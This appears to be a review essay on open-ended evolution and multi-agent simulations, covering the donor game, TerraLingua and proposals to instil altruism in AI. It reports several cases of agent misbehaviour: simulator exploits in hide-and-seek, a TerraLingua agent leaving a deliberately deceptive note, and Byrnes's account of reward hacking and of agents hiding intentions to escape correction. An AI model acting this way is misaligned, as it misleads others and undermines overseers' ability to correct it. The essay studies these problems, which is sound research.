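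This is good evidence that size and senses can determine whether a population makes a particular discovery, but much weaker evidence about whether discoveries continue. In a typical run with a compass, miners had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. In one of the largest worlds, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach and some groups evolved mining a second time, but this was not a new discovery.

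### A limited space of possible forms

A population would inevitably stagnate if it ran out of new forms. Life on Earth may avoid this. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* argues that the number of possible genotypes and bodies is so large that we should expect continuing novelty. Avida's list of functions, by contrast, has only nine entries.

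Hiroki Sayama designed Hash Chemistry to remove this limit. Its basic units come in a fixed number of types, but they can join into larger structures that compete as wholes. With 1,000 types, there are a million possible ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Sayama calls this expansion a "cardinality leap". The model scores structures with a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. This lets it score structures of any size without a separate test for each.

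*Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), which introduced the model, used control runs to show that selection drove the evolution of larger structures. But their growth was limited, and the simulation was slow. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed physical space so that any structure could compete with any other. It reported much stronger growth that appeared unbounded. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) note in *Hash Chemistry* that this version had low diversity and no spatial interactions between structures.

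Their newest version restores space by making each structure a connected patch of occupied squares on a grid. In each contest, the computer picks two occupied squares at random and compares the hash scores of the patches they belong to. It then copies the higher-scoring patch over the other one, with some deaths and mutations.

The result depended on grid size. In 20,000-step runs on grids up to 300 squares wide, patches usually stayed at two or three squares, even though the number of distinct patterns kept rising. On grids from 320 to 400 squares wide, at least half of the runs produced a single structure that took over most of the copying and filled about 65% of the grid.

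Large structures had an advantage independent of their scores because they took part in more contests and so had more chances to be copied. If a structure fills a fraction *f* of the occupied squares, its chance of taking part in a contest is 1 − (1 − *f*)², which is about 2% for a structure with 1% of the squares and 19% for one with 10%. On small grids, the edges cut off parts of growing structures before this advantage could build up. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, huge structures took over in 29 of 30 runs, including on the smaller grids.

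An enormous supply of possible forms was therefore not enough for complexity to grow in an interesting way. One case produced endless small variations, and in the other, structures took over just by being large. Horiguchi and Sayama had more success when they changed how structures competed. In one set of experiments, the outcome of some contests depended on the particular pair of opponents, which allowed cycles like those among the Core War programs. Populations explored the most patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, structures stayed small because none had a consistent advantage to build on.

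### Environments that do not change with their inhabitants

PolyWorld's agents settled on two food patches that never moved. A population might keep adapting if its environment kept changing in response. An early attempt at this was POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019. POET evolves learning environments together with the agents that solve them, to keep producing harder and more varied challenges. POET's algorithm generates and selects the environments, so the agents do not build the challenges themselves.

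Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their own environment, as beavers do when they build dams. Sharma (2026) tested in *Genesis* whether niche construction could keep complexity growing. Genesis has no overall fitness score, though its designer chose the qualities on which agents compete, such as energy efficiency. Seven of the 12 runs in an earlier experiment remained active by Sharma's measure, but the complexity of the agents' traits leveled off at 140–155 in all seven.

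Sharma then gave agents the ability to release a long-lasting chemical into nearby squares. Ten runs worked normally. In ten "sham" runs, agents incurred the same penalty for releasing the chemical, but none appeared. This controls for the penalty, so any difference between the two sets must come from the chemical. After 50,000 generations, the sequences of actions were equally complex in both sets (0.068), and the measure of trait complexity that had previously reached 140–155 was 0.00 in both.

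Sharma concludes that niche construction alone does not break the plateau, but the data support only a narrower conclusion because these populations never reached the earlier plateau. The chemical built up, but the agents' behavior did not respond to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about populations that do respond. In a follow-up that protected new kinds of agents from immediate competition, real and sham runs did differ in genome size and number of species. The follow-up had only two starting seeds and lasted 500 generations, so it at most justifies a larger test.

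### Technologies and goals that evolve together

Human technology has kept growing more complex, which suggests that culture can avoid some of these limits. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, modeled a society as two strings of ones and zeros. One string stands for its technology, and the other for its needs, problems and goals. Both can gain, lose or change a digit. The technology's effectiveness, *E*, is 1 if the strings are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The society's resources are

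*R* = *C*_S *E* − *C*_T (1 − *E*)

where *C*_S is the length of the goal string and *C*_T the length of the technology string. If both have ten digits and two of them don't match, *E* is 0.8 and the society gains 8 − 2 = 6 units, which allow it to try six changes. If six digits don't match, it loses 2 units. Longer strings can therefore earn more, but a poor match also costs more. Each society starts with a reserve of 100 units, and its run ends if it exhausts them.

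Winters and Charbonneau varied how strictly a society rejected changes that did not improve the match between its technology and its goals. They ran 1,000 simulations at each setting, and about 98% of all runs ended because resources ran out. When societies accepted almost any change, technology and goals drifted apart and every run collapsed. When they rejected nearly all changes that brought no improvement, societies survived longer, but most stayed stuck with strings of about 11 digits. Complexity kept growing only when selection was strong and there was still enough random change to disturb a good match. Growth could then accelerate, because a richer society could try more changes. Even at the setting with the most long-lived societies, only 11.4% lasted 10,000 generations.

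The 98% figure averages over all settings, including many where survival was practically impossible, so it does not estimate how often real societies stagnate. The more useful result is that letting goals change along with abilities did not guarantee growth and sometimes kept both simple. The model also leaves out social behavior, because each run contains one society with no individual members. *TerraLingua* (2026), by contrast, simulates a population of language-model agents.

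### Better foraging or richer social behavior

Bejjani and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of what agents did to each other as their worlds and senses improved. In a second world, Ocean, agents could attack and kill whatever stood in the nine squares in front of them, then eat what the victims left behind. Some agents could see the squares around them and others were blind. On the grid 512 squares wide, the averages were:

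| | Agents with vision | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Agents with vision were better at finding food than blind agents, and they attacked less often but more accurately. The exception was accuracy on the grid 128 squares wide, where agents with vision made 0.78 kills per attack and blind agents made 0.85. Blind agents sometimes crowded into corners, where even a careless attack was likely to hit something, so Bejjani and colleagues caution that a high kill rate is hard to interpret. Agents that could see only the squares next to them behaved much like blind ones.

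The study reports no cooperation in worlds of any size. Some of the conditions for it were present. Offspring appeared next to their parents, and agents inherited a visible color that might have served as a tag for recognizing relatives. But apart from passing resources to newborns, agents could not give food to one another, so they could help mainly by not attacking. The absence of cooperation therefore doesn't show that large worlds discourage it. Halving the damage from an attack led agents to attack less often and populations to grow.

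In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) gave agents many more ways to affect one another. The agents could send messages, make land more productive and program robots to work for them. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal strip of altered land and traveled along it, while robots helped raise its food production. The population's energy use rose sharply. Later the strip broke up and energy use fell again.

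Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. It does go beyond better foraging, since agents changed land that others could use. The evidence for communication is that agents' actions became more sensitive to messages over time. This shows that messages could influence behavior, but not that they carried useful information or benefited the sender or receiver. The Lausanne robots also evolved to follow lights, even though the robots emitting them were evolving to conceal food. Neither JaxLife nor the large grid worlds varied relatedness, which determined whether robots shared food and signaled honestly in the controlled experiments.

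## Populations of learning agents and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far inherited their behavior, but an agent that learns can also change its behavior during its lifetime. This makes experimenting less risky, because a clumsy attempt at helping briefly lowers the agent's score but doesn't end its family line. However, the agent keeps only the behavior that its reward reinforces, and in reinforcement learning the researcher chooses the reward. Agents that run on language models start out with a great deal of social behavior learned from human text.

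### Learning to share apples or to attack

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which agents also had to learn how to carry out either choice, over hundreds of steps. In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself.

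Each agent's neural network looks at the part of the grid in view and estimates how much future reward would follow from each of eight actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Training then moves the estimate for that action toward

*r* + *γ* × (the highest estimate at the next step)

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At the usual setting of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of an apple now.

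After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked often if apples grew back slowly or if a beam hit removed the rival for a long time. They attacked much less when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training, and when beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

Leibo and colleagues then paired peaceful and aggressive agents in every combination and used their average scores as payoffs. Most of the settings that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

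In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the qualifying distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. The extra capacity therefore helped agents learn the harder behavior in each game, whether it was aggressive or cooperative.

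Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. In Gathering, an attack takes time away from collecting apples now but brings more apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to attack. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a longer future supports cooperation.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, ran a much larger experiment at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. They could move, grab objects and lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, each hider gained a point at every step when all hiders were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards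 were the reverse. Nobody earned anything for using boxes or ramps, but both teams learned to use them:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
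| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes too before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. The seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box too. Like the vibrating soft robots, the seekers were exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Some hiders also ran out of the arena, using boxes as shields.

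In another version, three hiders had to protect scattered food from two seekers. The researchers froze the seekers at the start to give the hiders time to build, hoping they would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

Hiders also learned to divide up work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. But team members had no reason to cheat each other, since they all received the same reward. In the main experiments, all agents also used copies of the same network, so a team was much like a group of clones under group selection. Agents with separate networks also went through the same six stages, though more slowly, which suggests that the shared reward was enough for teamwork.

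The number of stages depended on how much the arena varied. Baker and colleagues saw all six when the walls, objects and starting positions were random, but only two in a fixed arena without inner walls. They thought even the varied arena would probably produce no more stages unless someone added to it. The skills also transferred poorly. On five new tasks with the same objects, agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones in only three, and not by much.

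### The donor game: passing strategies on as text

In the language-model societies below, the models' weights stay fixed for the whole run. An agent's behavior changes only when the text in its prompt changes, and one generation influences the next through the text it leaves.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used this kind of inheritance to study indirect reciprocity, which means helping others according to how they have treated third parties. Suppose a gift takes *c* from the donor and gives *b* to the recipient, and donors know a recipient's record with probability *q*. A rule of giving only to those who have given can then resist free riders if

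*qb* > *c*

which is Hamilton's rule with knowledge in place of relatedness. If gifts double in value, *q* must be above one half.

Like Tit for Tat, this rule can be invaded indirectly, here first by agents that give to everyone and then by free riders. An agent that punishes a free rider by refusing to give also damages its own record, unless others can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors a chain of up to three past gifts: what the recipient last gave, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on.

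The game worked as follows:

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, each write a strategy.
2. Each agent starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The donor decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice.
3. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents see the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own versions.
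4. The game starts again, for ten generations in total.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies with each of three models. If every donor gave away everything, agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units. Average wealth increased over the generations only with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several societies running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

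Two of the five Claude societies also failed to cooperate. Their agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, while those in the three successful societies gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Game models have similar thresholds, but five runs are too few to establish one here.

The differences between models may come partly from how each writes new strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had seen, and new GPT-4o agents often less generous. If this pattern is real, the supply of mutants matters here too, as it did among André and Nolfi's robots. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing it by placing new strategies in a fixed population. Selection also seems to have differed, since the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations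 of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run.

In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude societies became somewhat richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or a few times across all five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough to produce this gain, but the runs varied so much that it may also be due to chance.

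All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is a poor guide to current models. Vallinder and Hughes also warn that other prompts or games could change the results, and that one model's training data may have included more of this game than another's.

### TerraLingua: societies that leave notes

Agents in the donor game can only give or withhold. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built a world in which language-model agents also have to find food, and described it in *TerraLingua*. Its main rules are:

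- **Energy.** An agent starts with 50 units and loses one at every step. It gains energy by walking onto food, and it can give energy to a neighbor or take some without permission. It dies if it runs out.
- **Lifespan.** Every agent dies after 100 steps, however much energy it has.
- **Reproduction.** An agent can spend a fixed amount of energy to produce one offspring, which inherits its parent's personality scores with small random changes.
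- **Notes.** Agents can send messages to others in view, and can leave written notes on the ground. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy these notes, which can outlast their authors.

Each run began with 20 agents on a grid 50 squares wide and ended after 3,000 steps, or earlier if every agent died. Fitness was endogenous, meaning that no score decided which agents reproduced. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Under the standard rules, they saw only the current step and a short note they had written to themselves, so knowledge lasted mainly through notes.

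The researchers compared the standard world, where food was scarce, with seven variants, and ran each five times. In one variant agents had no personalities, and in another each note used 10 units of energy. The averages for the standard world and the other five variants were:

| Condition | Length of run (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No general encouragement in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 |
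| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Claude models then read the logs and labeled behaviors such as altruism or conflict. Agents gave each other energy in every condition, and helping was often more common than purely selfish behavior. They announced their movements so others could avoid them, divided the grid into zones, and offered energy to anyone who reported a new food source. One agent started a "collaboration wiki" with instructions for adding to it. Others wrote guides that gave each personality type a role, with anxious agents in charge of safety. About 41% of the agents in a community read a given note, compared with 6% of outsiders.

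Attempts at government were rare. In one run, an agent posted a "domination protocol" at step 2,599 that called for central leadership and the elimination of rivals. Four steps later, an agent wrote a note ordering everyone to report to a certain square. Manifestos for free collaboration appeared about 100 steps after that, followed by a note threatening anyone who collaborated without permission. The notes don't show how many other agents obeyed these commands.

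One agent also left a deceptive note warning that food was sparse in the south. In its written reasoning, the agent said it wanted to mislead others and keep the way clear for itself. The Lausanne experiments could not fully establish whether the robots' lights misled others or only concealed food. Here the agent stated a purpose, though the model that produced the statement was trained on many human stories about lying.

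Societies whose prompt encouraged creativity were the shortest-lived. Their agents wrote a great deal but rarely looked for food, and the logs record only about one birth for every 55 agents. The average run lasted 108 steps, so most of these societies ended when the first generation reached the age limit.

In TerraLingua, communities with plentiful food had the most aggression and displays of dominance of any condition, and their agents took energy from others who entered their territory. The fairest comparison is between the two conditions with a 20-step memory, which differed only in food supply. The researchers suggest that with less pressure to survive, agents defended territory instead of cooperating. In Gathering, abundance made agents less aggressive, because an attacker gained nothing when there were more apples than it could collect. TerraLingua's agents, however, could take energy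 directly from one another even when food was plentiful.

Shared notes helped agents build on earlier work but did not make the population more durable. Agents that could not read notes helped each other less and took energy from each other far more often. Their longest chain of notes building on earlier notes averaged 51 links, compared with 175 in the standard world. Yet societies whose agents could not read notes survived longest. The researchers think having less to read made it easier for agents to stay alive.

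### Recalled or invented?

These norms are emergent in that no programmer wrote them into the rules. But language models have learned about sharing, wikis and manifestos from human text, so agents may be repeating norms they already knew. Some TerraLingua agents announced at the first step that they were there to cooperate, before anyone had done anything to them. The researchers attribute the rarity of hostile behavior to the training that makes commercial models cooperative.

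The prompts also suggested many of the behaviors. The standard prompt told agents that they could "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight", among other things. Each agent had a score for dominance, which the researchers added partly to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. An agent told that it is assertive and controlling could have gotten the idea of a domination protocol from that description. Helping persisted when the researchers removed either the encouragement or the personalities, but they never removed both at once.

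A dispute about a simpler experiment helps separate what agents recall from what they produce together. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend an earlier study in which language models played a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name, such as F or J. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Whole populations settled on one name, even though each agent saw only its own past rounds and the prompt mentioned only one partner.

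Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned from the research literature how such games end. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

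Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that every model they asked took the task to be a game between two players. If each agent had stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed. They also point out that small groups of agents that always used another name could overturn an established one. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned their agreed name without any such group. An agent only acting out a known ending would have had no reason to switch.

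The reply is convincing about the name, because no text could have told the agents whether they would settle on F or J. It is less convincing about the habit of repeating what works, which Flint Ashery and colleagues accept may come from prior knowledge. The agents may therefore have formed a new convention through a disposition they already had. The same is probably true in TerraLingua, where agents had to choose a square for their command hub but already knew what a command hub was.

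Recall is a more serious problem when a game has a well-known outcome. One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that most models, when asked, said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

Asking a model whether it recognizes a game is a weak test, since it may recognize the game without using that knowledge to play. A stronger control is to invent a completely new game, though Barrie and Törnberg note that the game would still have to represent some human behavior worth studying. They also suggest examining the model's internals for signs of recognition, or measuring how predictable the prompt is to the model, but they don't establish whether either method would work for simulated societies.

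Another option is to control the training text, but this takes more than deleting certain words. In the text used to train the open model Olmo 3, *soft contamination* found close paraphrases of 76% of the items in one programming test and all of the items in another. Ordinary word matching misses such paraphrases. Human writing describes sharing and punishment in far more ways than it describes any programming problem, so removing every trace of them seems practically impossible. Testing models on events after their training ended, as *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) does, can rule out prior knowledge of those events, but not of most social norms, which are much older than any model.

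Researchers can instead compare models after giving them equal preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trained models on the same relevant examples before testing them. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in some models then largely no longer appeared sudden. They studied benchmarks, but the same method would suit the donor game. If Claude and GPT-4o societies still behaved differently after equal training on such games, unequal familiarity would be a less likely explanation.

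The replayed parasites in Avida suggest a further control. A researcher could rerun a society with the same prompts, but replace the messages and notes each agent receives with ones from an unrelated run. Norms that appeared just as often would have come mainly from the model, while norms that disappeared would have depended on agents responding to one another. TerraLingua includes a partial version of this test, a condition in which agents' notes were unreadable. Communities in that condition had more norms, by the observer's count, than those in any other. The researchers argue that these norms did not last, because agents could not preserve them in writing. The count also fits a simpler explanation, that the model supplies such norms whether or not anyone has written them down. The comparison can't settle the matter, because agents could still pass norms on in messages.

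## Proposals to grow an AI's values through social experience

TerraLingua's agents probably learned most of their norms from human text before the simulation began. Several researchers have proposed AIs that would instead come to care about others while growing up among them. Their plans draw on four possible sources of values. In the grazer world, a grazer's sharing rate could come from selection over many generations (evolution), the programmer (design), the grazer's own experience (learning), or copying older grazers when young (culture).

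### Social life as a source of intelligence

The broadest argument for raising AI among other agents is about intelligence more than values. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that AI now learns very well from the data it has, so progress increasingly depends on producing new data. Other agents are a good source because they pose new problems as they improve. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders' shelters gave the seekers something new to learn.

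They argue that intelligence in nature grew through processes such as arms races, competition to outwit rivals, social learning and the accumulation of culture. AI systems that mastered StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy already use some of these processes. They would count it as success if AI innovation kept building on itself, as human innovation does. Their argument gives no particular reason to expect kindness, because outwitting a rival creates new problems just as well as helping one does.

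### Altruism tested in closed worlds

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) also proposes using social life to produce altruism. Cannell expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to work much like a brain. Evolution has produced brains that are both intelligent and fairly altruistic, so he wants to copy evolution's solution and improve on it. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a virtual world sealed off from the real one.

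Empowerment is an agent's ability to affect its own future. One common measure is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes, or how much knowing the action helps predict the outcome. An agent that picks at random among four moves leading to four different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it is locked in a cell where no move changes its position, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Another agent could raise the prisoner's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits by unlocking the cell, without knowing where the prisoner wanted to go.

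In Cannell's design, an agent develops as follows:

1. It starts out selfish and seeks its own empowerment. He thinks any intelligent learner needs such a drive, because the world rarely gives direct rewards for complex behavior.
2. It grows up among other agents. To predict what they will do, it has to learn what they want.
3. A built-in mechanism connects these learned models of others to the agent's own goal.
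4. By adulthood, its goal has become a weighted average of what others want, or simply their empowerment. Others who are themselves altruistic count for more.

An agent that turns altruistic too early may learn too little about the world and about others, while one that turns too late may already be powerful and selfish.

Cannell thinks an agent can easily learn what others want, but that connecting this knowledge to its goal is hard, because nobody can tell in advance which of its billions of artificial connections will come to represent other agents' wishes. He thinks brains solve this problem with crude inborn detectors. Babies, for example, are born with a face detector that responds to patterns as simple as a smiley face. It is active at the same time as the neurons that are learning to recognize real faces, so the brain can find those neurons and connect them to inborn behavior. Crude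 detectors for smiles or tone of voice could likewise attach concern to an agent's detailed models of other minds. Unlike evolution, AI researchers could also locate the right circuits in one trained agent and build them into the next.

The simboxes would test whether such designs work, starting with text adventures and progressing to rich virtual worlds. The agents compete and cooperate to survive but don't evolve. Researchers compare designs over many runs and keep those whose agents are both capable and altruistic. Human judges score how the agents treat each other and can inspect their thoughts. The agents never receive the scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges.

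They also must not suspect that they are being tested. Cannell would therefore raise them in worlds without computers or the concept of computers, and use magic as a stand-in for technology. He would also keep out religions that promise rewards after death for good behavior, since such rewards would give a selfish agent a reason to act kindly.

The final test comes when one agent has gained power over its whole world. It can bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, but only by giving up its own life, or it can keep its power at their expense. Choosing to save them would count as success. The researchers could also copy the losing agents out of several worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in. Cannell wants agents as altruistic as the most altruistic people, but does not aim for perfection.

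A sympathetic reader raised several doubts in *Blog post review*. A simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society, which needs a great deal of computing power. The instincts behind altruism may also have taken half a billion years to evolve, so finding substitutes by trial and error could take a huge number of runs. Cannell answers the concern about computing power by saying that agents can share most of their memory and skills, so 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once. The reviewer suspected that this sharing would conflict with the need to test many different sets of instincts.

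The review also points out that human altruism comes mixed with a desire to look good. An AI that inherited both might persuade people that it was helping them when it was not. A commenter added that a test is useful only if the other agents are humanlike, and doubted that anyone could build such agents without first copying human minds into computers. Language models have since made it much easier to fill a world with humanlike characters. However, these models were trained on text about computers and simulations, so they could not be the agents under test and might reveal to those agents that their world is simulated.

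### Innate social drives

Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that growing up in society makes people kind only because they are born with social drives. He is responding to the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI to learn mostly from its own experience through reinforcement learning. They propose rewarding an agent based on a combination of measurable signals, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, with user feedback adjusting the combination.

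Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, an agent can learn exactly what makes others suffer without minding that they do. Hunters and soldiers, for example, use their understanding of other minds to kill more effectively.

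On Byrnes's account, the brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning, and in most people the inborn reward function includes social terms. Fitting in feels good, just as eating when hungry does, and people are especially drawn to imitate those they admire. Culture can teach a child which norms to follow because the child already wants to follow norms. Without such drives, an agent might cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it and betray others in the remaining 5%. Byrnes notes that psychologists who tried to teach empathy to psychopaths mostly taught them to fake it better.

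Byrnes makes a partial exception for language models. During its initial training, a model learns to produce the letter that comes next in a text, so it picks up human behavior directly, without needing to want anything. He therefore takes a chatbot's apparent niceness as some evidence that it really is nice, but he does not extend this reasoning to agents that learn mainly from rewards.

The rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest would not supply the missing drives. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for positive feedback could force people to give it. Researchers can correct such exploits today by changing the reward and retraining, but Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its intentions. A commenter suggested that companies may have to solve the problem anyway, since an AI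 that cheats all the time is not very useful. Byrnes agreed that companies will fix the cheating they can see, but he thinks this will stop working as reinforcement learning becomes more powerful.

Success for him would be a reward function written out in enough detail for others to examine, with strong reasons to expect that an agent trained on it would care about people. Kind behavior would not be enough evidence, because a selfish agent could fake it. He thinks such a reward function probably exists and suggests copying the relevant part of the human one, but no one knows how that part works. The titles of his later posts, such as *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), suggest he still considered the problem unsolved.

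Even an AI with humanlike drives might reach conclusions that most people would reject, especially if it thought much faster and for much longer than they do. Byrnes replies that people already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will want. But later generations could usually correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and a mistake by a very powerful AI might be permanent. Byrnes presents his approach only as possibly the least bad option.

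### Where the two plans conflict

Both plans assume that an agent can understand others without caring about them, so Cannell needs a mechanism to connect that understanding to the agent's goal. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) called the two approaches very similar and included Cannell's replies alongside his own objections.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how complicated the inborn part is. Byrnes guessed that human social instincts consist of around 30 separate reactions, and he guessed that Cannell expected about five. If there are 30, working them out will take a long research project. Cannell replied that he too sees this as a big project, and that much of it would be testing and improving such mechanisms in simulations.

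Byrnes also objected to making human empowerment the AI's goal. Options are like money in the bank, which people have to spend to enjoy anything. An AI that always wanted people to have as many options as possible later would never want them to use those options now. It might even try to remove their desire for friendship or beauty and leave only a desire for power. Cannell suggested giving the AI a deadline, so that it maximized people's empowerment in 2048, for example, and was indifferent to what they did with it in 2049. He would also have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly and limit how much it could change them. These additions answer much of the objection, but they bring back some of the detailed human values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

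Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about the simboxes. Byrnes strongly supports building them, but mainly to check a theory that already gives good reasons to expect altruism. He warns that if researchers simply tried designs until one behaved well, the same design might turn out differently in the real world, where agents know about computers. Cannell replied that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 are about equally altruistic, despite the difference in what they know, and that a good design should be at least as robust as a human brain. This is a reasonable standard, but the comparison doesn't show that an artificial design would meet it.

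### An artificial caring drive

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton thinks people cannot dominate machines more intelligent than themselves. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution had done a lot to make this possible, for example by making a baby's crying unbearable to its mother. He was still arguing for the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). However, Entrepreneur reported that he said he did not know how to build such instincts.

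An earlier online post, *Recreating the caring drive*, outlines an experiment that might help:

1. Researchers train a "mother" agent to survive in a varied virtual world.
2. A weaker "baby" agent appears next to it. From then on, the mother's reward depends only on how long the baby survives.
3. If the mother seems to care for the baby, researchers change the world drastically to see whether it still does.
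4. They look for the parts of its neural network that produce the caring, and find out how to change whom it cares for.
5. They build a new version of the mechanism from scratch, aimed at humans.

The post rejects the idea that an AI will become friendly just because someone raises it like a child. A good result would be a mother that finds creative ways to protect its baby in unfamiliar situations, through a mechanism that researchers can understand and redirect. The post focuses on parental care rather than friendship because friends can have selfish reasons to cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and people may have nothing to offer a superintelligent AI.

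The experiment rewards the mother for every moment its baby stays alive, so the mother could score very well by freezing it. *Recreating the caring drive* acknowledges this flaw but suggests that training may produce a simple, general form of caring before the agent is clever enough for such tricks. A caring drive can also attach to something other than its intended target. Many people satisfy an urge to look after small creatures by keeping pets, and a powerful AI could find or create something it preferred to look after.

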